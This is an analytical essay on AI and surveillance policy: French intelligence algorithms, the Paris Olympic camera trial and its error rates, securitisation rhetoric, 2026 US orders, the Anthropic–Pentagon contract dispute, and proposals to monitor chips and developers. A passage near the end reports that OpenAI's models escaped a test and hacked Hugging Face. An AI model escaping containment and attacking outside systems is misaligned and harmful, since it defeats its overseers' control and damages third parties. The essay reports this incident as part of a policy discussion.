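The Constitutional Council, which can strike down legislation, accepted in June 2025 that the extension to organised crime served a public interest. But it also examined the 2021 rule on web addresses, which it had never reviewed. It found that the rule allowed large-scale analysis of data that could reveal the content of communications, without sufficient limits, and struck down both the rule and the extension. Mazauric said that the agencies had not yet used web addresses in their algorithms, and thought this had influenced the judges.

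The 2026 bill would allow only addresses with a defined link to a threat, such as pages of terrorist propaganda or addresses whose structure reveals a method of cyberattack. The delegation supported it and said that separating the revealing part of each address from the rest was not technically practical. A shorter list of addresses would reduce what the agencies learn, but the software would presumably still have to check many innocent people's browsing against that list.

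Agencies have used the power much less than the number of extensions suggests. The delegation counted eight algorithms since 2017, six of which were still running in May 2026. A government report to Parliament, described in Intelligence Online's *Techniques de renseignement* (2026), also counted six in service. Each algorithm takes about eighteen months to design. The delegation acknowledged that some had not produced the results the agencies hoped for, but thought it too early to draw firm conclusions because the settings take time to adjust and the law had kept changing.

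That defence may be correct, but it is weak nine years after the first algorithm went into service, and the public has little evidence for judging it. French officials have disclosed far less about what the algorithms have found than the American oversight board did about the bulk phone records.

### How the cameras became an Olympic measure

In 2011 a law replaced the word "vidéosurveillance" with "vidéoprotection" throughout French legislation. A senator had explained that the government wanted to emphasise the technology's protective character. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official assessment of the Olympic trial, mentions the change when discussing its own vocabulary. The committee avoided terms such as "intelligent" and "augmented" cameras, which it considered commentary rather than science or law.

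Automated video analysis had been spreading in France for years before the Games. Nice, Marseille and other cities had bought systems, and the national railway SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP had their own programmes. La Quadrature du Net (2023), a digital rights group, had documented these systems since 2019 and considered them illegal. In July 2022 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, said that only a specific law could authorise police to use such systems.

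By then the government had drafted a clause for an earlier security bill, and the Council of State had given an opinion on it in October 2021. In May 2022, serious crowd problems at the Champions League football final outside Paris led officials and senators to recommend a legal framework before the Olympics. La Quadrature du Net argued that the government chose the Games deliberately, because their exceptional character makes unusual measures easier to introduce. The chronology partly supports this, since the proposal came before the incident that officials later cited for it. But the security problem was real. Organisers expected more than 13 million spectators, and officials considered the risk of terrorism high.

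The law of May 2023 was fairly restrictive. It allowed the software only at sporting, recreational and cultural events particularly exposed to terrorism or serious danger to people, and on nearby transport. It banned facial recognition, other biometric identification and links to other databases of personal information. A prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use for at most a month. No decision about a person could be based on an alert alone. The trial was due to end on 31 March 2025.

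### What the cameras detected

A decree listed eight events that the software could look for. The evaluation committee's findings were very different from one to the next:

| Event | Alerts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Person or vehicle in a forbidden area | RATP 1,546; SNCF 893 | 21%; 26% |
| Excessive crowd density | RATP 346; Paris police 401 | 12%; 10% |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police 21 | None |
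| Abandoned object | RATP 193; SNCF 629 | 78%; 67% |
| Sudden crowd movement | Paris police 2 | None, but too few to judge |
| Fire | Paris police 7 | 3 |
| Weapon | Tested only in Cannes | Many |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Tested by Paris police and Cannes | Too many to be useful |

The RATP figures come from the Olympics, the police figures from the Paralympics, and SNCF's from 56 days of use.

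In Cannes, the weapon detector reacted to people scratching their noses, and the fall detector mistook a pavement for a person. The fire detectors reacted to illuminated signs. More troublingly, the software sometimes classified people sitting still, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects. France's human rights commission (CNCDH) had warned about the underlying problem in its *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024). Software makers usually choose the training images, so they largely decide what counts as normal behaviour in a public place.

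Correct alerts were not always useful. Of 102 genuine unattended objects that SNCF's system found during the Olympics, 81 were cleaning or maintenance equipment. RATP recorded 1,569 correct alerts in the same period, but staff passed only 14 to the command post. During the Cannes film festival, the software raised 37,194 alarms, and none of the 25,639 that staff processed required anyone to go to the scene.

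The committee also could not establish how many real incidents the software had missed. Measuring that requires people to watch the same footage, or to stage events and check whether the software detects them, and the operators rarely did either.

The committee called the number of interventions extremely small for the money and equipment involved. Paris police made one, after an intrusion at the Vaires-sur-Marne rowing site. SNCF made four during the Olympics and Paralympics, and RATP made a few. In Cannes, a weapon alert at the Christmas market led officers to a blunt sword won at a fairground stall. None of the interventions the committee described involved terrorism. Still, it judged the system's usefulness "limited but real", because alerts had helped some staff focus on risky places and RATP had halved its response time.

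The software was also less useful during the Olympics than at ordinary events. So many police, soldiers and volunteers were present that it added little, and SNCF did not use it in stations near the Stade de France. It worked best where there were too few officers to watch the whole area but enough to respond to an alert. That is a reasonable case for using it at large, thinly patrolled sites, but it undermines the argument that the Olympics made the software necessary.

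### Three bills after the Games

The committee considered it a political choice whether to abandon the trial, extend it or make it permanent, and declined to make a recommendation. It found no breach of the law or of fundamental rights, but repeated warnings from the CNIL and others that experiments can accustom people to intrusive surveillance.

A report from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, described the technology as interesting but said it was too early to judge it. In its own report, the Sénat, the upper house, found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the technology permanent or abandoning it. It saw several arguments for continuing the trial, including the unanimous support of the police and transport operators who had used the software.

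The government had already moved to extend the trial. According to La Quadrature du Net (2026), Parliament passed an extension, but the Constitutional Council struck it down in April 2025 because it was unrelated to the rest of the bill. The trial had expired a few weeks earlier. Because the objection was procedural, the government could try again, and that summer it included the cameras in a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. Parliament was still debating that bill in early 2026.

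That summer a third bill, the public order measure RIPOST, became law, and the Constitutional Council upheld almost all of it. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) lists algorithmic video first among the measures it says expand police surveillance. RIPOST is a general law, best known for its penalties for unauthorised raves, so the legal provisions for algorithmic video are no longer tied to the Olympics.

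### Did routine matter more than emergency?

The Paris School holds that the everyday work of security professionals extends surveillance more than declared emergencies do. The French case supports this claim fairly well, because cities, transport companies and software firms had spread the technology before ministers presented it as an Olympic necessity, and some continued outside the new rules. The evaluation committee heard that some local authorities were still using unlawful systems during the trial. In December 2024 the CNIL ordered the interior ministry and six municipalities to correct breaches in their use of other video analysis software, which examines recorded footage.

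But routine use had not given the technology a secure legal basis. The government needed a statute, and the Games provided a good occasion to ask for one. The new law also led SNCF and RATP to cancel tests planned for 2024 in a European project, because the project's software could follow people by features such as the colour of their clothes, which the law did not allow.

The intelligence algorithms fit the claim less well. Terrorist attacks strongly influenced the original law, but the legislative calendar had more influence on later changes. Parliament had set deadlines to limit the power, and these also gave the government regular opportunities to ask for more. Routine could also slow expansion, since the agencies took about eighteen months to design each algorithm and never used the web addresses they had requested.

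The French case also differs from the quiet software upgrades that interest the Paris School, because opponents had several public opportunities to object. The Constitutional Council blocked two extensions in 2025, one on privacy grounds and the other because of how Parliament had passed it. Professionals developed the tools and asked for wider powers as part of their routine work, while attacks and major events made those requests easier to grant.

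### Can the experiment fail?

The government replies to its critics that a democracy should introduce a new technology through a limited trial, authorised by parliament and evaluated by independent people, after which elected members vote on what happens next. This is much better than starting with secret presidential orders, as the American programmes did, or letting each mayor buy whatever a company is selling. The CNIL itself had asked for a specific law after a democratic debate. The Olympic trial also produced public evidence of failure, which governments seldom volunteer about their own surveillance systems.

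The reply is convincing only if a bad result can end the trial, which cannot happen if weak results are treated as a reason to extend it. The committee approved its evaluation plan on 25 July 2024, the day before the opening ceremony, and had about nine months to do its work. Almost all the evidence concerned one company's software. Because of these limits, the Sénat concluded that it could not judge the technology, and it then leaned towards continuing. The parliamentary delegation reasoned similarly about the intelligence algorithms, treating their uneven results as a reason to be patient and collect more data.

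Supporters can fairly argue that a short trial with immature software should not rule out a technology permanently, and the Cannes system did improve between the film festival and the Christmas market. This is a reason to run better tests, with a standard that Parliament sets beforehand. For example, Parliament could have required police to stop using the software to look for abandoned objects unless at least half of the alerts were correct. That part of the trial would then have ended, because the figures from RATP and SNCF were below that threshold.

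## How governments have described AI as a threat, and what that justified

French officials justified using AI for surveillance by pointing to terrorism and crowd safety. Governments also describe AI itself as a danger, warn of what will happen if a rival masters it first or, in some recent American reports, treat opponents of AI as a threat. Studies of official language about AI in the United States, the European Union, China and the Gulf states provide fairly good evidence that officials talk this way, but much less evidence of what the talk has led governments to do. Laws, orders and contracts are better evidence of that.

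### Counting words in official texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tested their distinction between threat language and risk language on 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, and two news outlets, CNN and the *New York Times*. They labelled passages with thirty codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

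In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "militarization" accounted for 10.67 per cent of the codings and "regulation" for 3.34 per cent. The report referred to China 696 times. In President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "militarization" accounted for 1.60 per cent and "regulation" for 20.32 per cent. Scientific organisations more often presented humanity as the thing in danger.

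Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to institutions, saying that security bodies look for adversaries while civilian departments look for risks to manage. They also noticed more threat language under President Donald Trump's first administration and more risk language under Biden's, but considered that evidence inconclusive. There are too few texts to separate the two explanations, because the commission's report and Biden's order differ in both respects.

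The researchers also selected government documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so their results cannot show how common such discussion is in official talk about AI overall. The counts also cannot distinguish describing a threat from demanding a response to it. "Militarization" made up 43.7 per cent of the codings in a Congressional Research Service report, but the report's subject was AI and national security.

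Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared policy texts from the United States, the EU and China. Their software moved a window of fifteen terms through each collection and recorded which terms fell inside it together. They then scored each pair of terms:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and a score of 1 means they always appear together. Suppose "safety" appears in 100 of 1,000 windows, "health" in 50, and both in 20. They would share five windows by chance, so they appear together four times as often as expected, and their score is 2 ÷ 5.64, or about 0.35.

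| Texts | Term most closely tied to "safety" | Score | Windows containing that term |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Health | 0.517 | 975 |
| United States | Robustness | 0.383 | 15 |
| China | Stability | 0.242 | 135 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three powers use the same vocabulary to govern different things. On their reading, the EU certifies a product, the United States tries to make an engineering system reliable, and China protects social order. (The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security.)

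The European result is based on plenty of text, but the American one is weakly supported. Because a single use of a word places it in fifteen overlapping windows, "robustness" seems to appear only once in the American material. "Safety" appears only 26 times, too few to establish how a country understands safety. "Surveillance" appears 42 times, but the method cannot show whether those passages propose surveillance or warn against it. Guo and Zhang also acknowledge that officials may not follow the ideal that policy texts describe.

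### Security language in China and the Gulf

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) argued from the Chinese government's statements that Beijing presented AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Beijing mostly wanted these groups' effort, whereas in standard securitisation theory a speaker needs an audience's permission to break the rules.

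Official statements are good evidence of what Beijing wanted, but not of whether the security language led to the AI effort. Some provinces and companies had made AI plans before the central government adopted its national strategy in 2017, and they had commercial reasons to continue. Zeng also warned that the security framing could make the industry inward-looking and damage it.

*ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes how ChatGPT's release made the Chinese government worry about losing technological ground and about its ideological and regime security, and treats China's rules on generative AI as a response. These worries favoured different policies. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), the final rules of July 2023 dropped a draft requirement for every service to obtain a licence in advance, but kept security assessments, the filing of algorithms with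 the authorities and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". The change spared companies a delay while preserving the Party's control over what their products could generate.

Seloom (2025), in *Securitising AI*, examines national strategies, surveillance systems and the management of major events in Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Seloom argues that these governments use AI to justify and exercise their rule, presenting the technology as modernisation while building predictive policing and biometric surveillance into everyday administration. The Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf* adds that the region's ethical frameworks for AI exempt security uses.

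This resembles the Paris School's account of powers that grow through routine, and the use of major events recalls the Paris Olympics. Case studies like Seloom's can show how a justification relates to a system, but they cannot easily show whether the governments would have bought the cameras anyway. Gulf states watched their residents closely long before AI became a national project. It is also hard to tell whether an audience has accepted a threat claim in countries where no independent legislature could reject it.

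### The race with China as an argument against regulation

In the United States, critics have mostly complained that security language weakens oversight of AI companies. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that the national security benefits of moving faster outweigh any risks that oversight would remove.

Abiri has good evidence that politicians and companies cite foreign competition and national security to oppose AI regulation. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. Its supporters warned of losing an arms race. OpenAI told the government that state rules could undermine national security, and Google asked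 for federal law to override them.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a similar argument about military AI. They point out that American engineers set limits on acceptable risk even during the nuclear arms race. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, later proposed a ceiling for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now use a supposed race with China to set their own, looser limits, and that elected institutions should make that decision instead.

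Abiri's account fits 2025 well, but it overstates how consistently the language favours deregulation. Many of the company statements answered a government request for ideas on sustaining American "dominance", which helps explain why the companies used that language. Some companies also asked for more government capacity. Anthropic, for example, wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly. Abiri reads Dario Amodei's 2023 warning to Congress about grave threats as encouraging acceleration, but Amodei also called for testing new models in the same testimony. Security arguments have also supported export controls and proposals to monitor chips and developers.

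In 2026 the race argument delayed a US executive order on AI and probably helped to keep it voluntary, but did not prevent it. On 21 May Trump called off the signing, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (quoted in binarybreakaway (2026), *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). Less than two weeks later he signed a version that Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called nearly identical. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets that order and a memorandum issued the same week as a turn towards caution.

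This debate is mainly about what the government may require of companies, but surveillance depends more on the government's own powers. Three measures from 2026 matter most for those powers.

### Three American measures and their powers over data

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

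The order gives the government access to a model but no authority to collect data on people, including the conversations of the model's users. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order, which Trump had revoked. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, so the new order demands less in that respect.

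Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that an intelligence agency will make the most important judgments using secret criteria, with no duty to give Congress an unclassified summary. That is a serious weakness. Hickok also criticises the order for ignoring privacy, although companies train these models on vast amounts of personal information. This is less worrying as a route to surveillance, because an agency can learn far more about someone from a data broker than from the fragments of training text a model retains. Early access to the models is a greater concern, because it could help the NSA find better tools for analysing data it already holds. The order calls for rules on how the government uses the models but leaves their content for later.

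National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) followed on 5 June. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes it as an attempt to speed up the use of AI while protecting the systems from foreign theft. The memorandum itself, published by the White House as *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), contains no new power to collect data on people. It tells the director of national intelligence to prioritise intelligence on foreign AI technology, and orders agencies to set up shared exchanges of data and models "consistent with applicable authorities". Those exchanges could give more analysts access to existing information.

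The memorandum ordered a classified annex within 90 days, and the public cannot check its contents. Surveillance can also be authorised in secret, as it was when Stellar Wind began under a secret presidential order, so the published text cannot establish on its own what surveillance the government has authorised.

The second reason is that NSPM-11 removed limits on using data. It rescinded a Biden memorandum of October 2024. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the framework accompanying that memorandum banned some uses of AI outright and required safeguards for others. One of the banned uses was tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech. NSPM-11 instead forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which adds little because unlawful surveillance was already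 forbidden. It also ordered a new governance policy within 90 days, which could restore some of the detail, but it did not require the policy to include the old bans.

Trump announced the third measure, the "Super Intelligence Force", on 4 October after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

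That describes a consultation, and the announcement creates no new authority to collect data. Whether the force has any role in collecting data would depend on its founding documents. But its leaders already have considerable powers. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and the commission can order companies to hand over information about their business practices. Because an intelligence chief jointly leads this domestic consultation, it is more important to know what the force may share, and with whom.

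### What Anthropic refused and what the law allows

The most direct argument about AI and domestic surveillance was over a contract between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic supplied its Claude models on terms that excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use the models for all lawful purposes. Officials said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, that they had no interest in it, and that a supplier should not decide how the military uses its tools.

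Amodei replied that the law had not caught up with AI. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's location history. Phone apps and advertising firms collect similar information, and brokers sell it to anyone who pays. Agencies have argued that the ruling does not cover data they buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data and did not think it needed a warrant to search the U.S. portion. The NSA later acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet connections.

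Internal rules require an intelligence purpose for such purchases, and the intelligence agencies adopted common safeguards for sensitive data in 2024. Neither requires a judge to approve the purchases. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to restrict them, but the Senate did not take it up.

Officials could therefore sincerely promise to obey the law, while Anthropic could still sincerely fear that "all lawful purposes" included using AI to build profiles of Americans from purchased records. The department had a good argument that elected institutions should set the rules for surveillance. But those institutions had set very few rules in this area, so Anthropic's contract was one of the few outside limits on how the department could use the company's models.

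On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to give way, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label designed for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department that night. After criticism, it added a clause barring the intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. The department accepted that clause, which suggests that the dispute was as much about who would control the limits as about what they were.

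Anthropic sued, and the early rulings were split. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

NSPM-11 then made the department's position general policy. It directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no "commercial entity or adversary" can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. The stated purpose is to protect "warfighters". Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. According to a summary from Fudan University, analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, linked the clause on suppliers directly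 to the Anthropic dispute.

The clause most clearly covers a company that switches off or alters a system during an operation, which is a reasonable military concern. It is less clear whether the clause also covers a contract that excludes domestic surveillance from the start. If officials read it that broadly, they could treat a privacy condition as a danger to soldiers.

By then the department had other suppliers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records agreements in May to use AI from eight companies, not including Anthropic, on classified networks. In mid-June Hickok quoted a post by Hegseth saying the department had "kicked @AnthropicAI out of our building—forever". Anthropic had lost the department's business after keeping its conditions. Congress had still not required a warrant for purchased data.

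### Europe's exemption for national security

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates public authorities as well as companies. It bans some practices, such as building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and tightly restricts live facial recognition by police in public places. But it does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a government agency or a private contractor operates them.

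The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded only military systems. National governments added an exclusion for national security in their joint position of December 2022 and kept it in the final negotiations, although the European Parliament's text did not include it. France pressed hardest for the exclusion. In January 2025 the journalism group Investigate Europe reported, from records of closed meetings, that French representatives had insisted on keeping it and that several other governments had supported them.

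Their main legal argument was that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. This is a strong reason for keeping the EU out of managing intelligence services, but a weaker one for a complete exemption. In its 2020 rulings on communications data, including the French case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by citing national security when it orders companies to keep or analyse their customers' data.

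A service whose system falls within the exemption does not have to follow the Act's bans or its rules on testing, documentation and human oversight. But the exemption does not authorise agencies to collect data. A French intelligence service still needs a basis in French law for each algorithm, and European privacy law still applies to many of the companies that supply the data.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, so if police use the same software to investigate ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use. However, intelligence services seldom disclose which systems they run, so an outsider would struggle to discover that a system had been used for something the exemption doesn't cover. The governments that wanted the exemption are also the first to decide what counts as national security.

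## Proposals to monitor chips, computing customers and AI developers

Governments justify powers like Section 702 and the French algorithms by the threat that some people pose, and AI is at most a tool for finding those people. Some researchers argue that technology, and AI in particular, could become so dangerous that governments need to know who is building it and with what equipment. This argument is an example of macrosecuritisation because the claimed threat is to humanity as a whole. The resulting proposals range from making everyone wear a camera around their neck to requiring paperwork from a few companies.

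### The vulnerable world argument

The most far-reaching version comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (both helpful and harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom thinks only luck has kept us from drawing one.

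Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Some people would have used the method out of hatred or delusion, or just to see what happened. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 7,700 people in a world of 7.7 billion, would destroy a city even if they died doing it.

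He then argues that milder responses would fail. Scientists elsewhere would rediscover a secret, nobody could remove all the glass and metal, and punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Even halving the number of such people might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or thousands. The state would have to intercept almost every attempt. If police stopped 99 per cent of 7,700 attackers, 77 cities would still be lost. Because police could not know in advance who the attackers were, they would have to watch everyone. A country that refused to watch its people this way would endanger all the others, so for some technologies the argument also requires a global authority.

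Bostrom illustrates this with a "freedom tag", a device worn around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, which AI software interprets. If the software detects suspicious activity, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer or send a drone or the police.

Bostrom suggests that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of global output if the cost fell in future to about $140 per person per year. For 7.7 billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. This was under 1 per cent of global output in 2019 after adjusting for differences in local prices, and a little over 1 per cent at market exchange rates, so cost would not be the main obstacle on either measure.

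Bostrom's conclusions are conditional, though readers often take the tag for a recommendation. He leaves open whether a black ball exists, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none does. The strength of his argument for more surveillance depends on how likely the hypothesis is, and he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" once the dangers of despotism and enforced conformity are included. When a reader objected that the forum essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* had presented the system as Bostrom's plan, its author conceded that the wording was sloppy.

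Bostrom argues that a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning, while a monitoring system would take years to build. He therefore considers building the system early and leaving it mostly unused, and suggests that a careful project started in calm might prevent a worse one started in a crisis. The rushed passage of the Patriot Act gives that idea some support. But a standby system depends on rules about when officials may use it, and the NSA's searches of stored phone records showed that an agency can break such rules for a long time.

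Evidence also could never show that the system was unnecessary, because years without a catastrophe could be due to successful monitoring, luck, or the absence of any black ball.

### Reports on large training runs

Bostrom mentions AI mainly as one of several technologies that states might race to develop. People who apply his reasoning to AI usually expect the technology to make biological or cyber attacks easier, or to escape human control. Unlike the easily made bomb Bostrom imagines, the most capable AI models have required enormous numbers of specialised chips to train, so a government could monitor the chips instead of the public.

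President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations (individual additions and multiplications). The reports had to cover protection against theft and the results of safety tests. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to declare the clusters' size and location.

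When Biden signed the order, outside estimates suggested that no existing model had reached 10^26 operations. The reporting duty therefore applied to a few companies and collected nothing about the public. Its legal basis was more questionable, because the order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for mobilising industry, to supervise software routinely. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final, and his order of June 2026 relies on developers to volunteer.

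### Identity checks for cloud customers

Someone who cannot buy thousands of chips can rent them over the internet. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. The companies would collect customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. They would also tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

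The duty concerning large-model training would have affected few customers, but the identity check applied to accounts of any size, including free trials. It would have covered a student in Nairobi renting one server for a website. Companies would also have had to ask Americans for some information about themselves to determine which customers were foreign.

The identity check dates from January 2021, when Trump ordered the department to write a rule requiring it because foreign hackers were renting American servers. Biden's order added the reports on AI training three years later. The proposal had not become a binding rule when Trump revoked Biden's order. The revocation removed the instruction behind the training reports but left the 2021 order in place, so if the department revived the rule, it could require identity checks without mentioning AI.

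### Checking where chips are

American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade them by shipping chips through other countries. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location before they are exported. Congress did not pass it that year.

One method locates a chip without satellite positioning. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds there and back, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light allows, so a chip in Shenzhen could not pass for one in Frankfurt. However, a smuggler who extracted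 the key could still answer from somewhere other than the chip's location.

A location check reveals roughly where a machine is but not what work it does, so it is one of the least intrusive proposals when the machine is in a data centre. But the export rules had also covered at least one high-end gaming card, the RTX 4090, and checking the location of a card in someone's home comes much closer to tracking a person.

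Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, opposed mandatory controls built into the hardware. After Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 over alleged backdoors, its chief security officer wrote that its chips contained none and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. The comparison is fair for a remote "kill switch", which an intruder could also use, but weaker for a location check, which gives nobody access to the data on the chip. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built location software that customers could choose to install.

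### Incident reports and inspectors

Several states have passed laws requiring incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Illinois has passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three.

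The threat behind these laws became real in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The law had not covered the incident, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That is a good argument for a wider definition of an incident, but it gives little support to customer identity checks, since the models belonged to the developer and escaped from its own test.

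Other proposals would give federal agencies more power. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a model, arguing that the model poses no unacceptable danger. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours. An agency could then examine the model and require every relevant developer to improve its security.

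Ortega's definition would cover near misses, which is useful because aviation regulators learn much from accidents that almost happened. But it could also put information about users into the reports. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help an amateur break into a power company, then finds a conversation in which it did. The customer's actions are part of that incident, so Ortega's scheme would need a rule on whether the agency learns the customer's name. A report can describe how a safeguard failed without identifying anyone, although the police may have good reason to ask for a name if an attack is under way.

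*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes regular government interviews with AI companies' employees, hotlines for urgent warnings, and auditors stationed inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. It argues that a threat need only be plausible to justify preparation. That standard suits drills and interviews, but it would be much too low for intercepting communications, because almost any scenario a specialist can describe in detail will seem plausible.

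None of these federal proposals had become law by autumn 2026, when Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk. The government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is weaker than a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. For privacy, both the draft and its critics focus on the right target, since the dispute is over how closely to inspect companies.

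### Why a compute threshold matters to privacy

A compute threshold decides who has to report, so it also decides whom the government watches. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI since 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second and might average 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate one chip completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. With rental at $2 per chip per hour, training runs of different sizes would need roughly the following:

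| Operations | Chips needed for 90 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,000 | $140 million |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | $14 million |
| 10^24 | 320 | $1.4 million |
| 10^23 | 32 | $140,000 |

Only very large companies and governments are likely to spend $140 million on one training run. At 10^24 floating-point operations, the group includes universities and medium-sized firms, and at 10^23 it includes small start-ups and some wealthy individuals. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", but its duties fall on the developer and do not involve monitoring computing customers.

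The case for a high threshold assumes that dangerous models will stay expensive to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, weakened that assumption on 4 December 2026 when he reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so most of those models fall outside its definition, although a company remains covered if it has trained even one model above that threshold.

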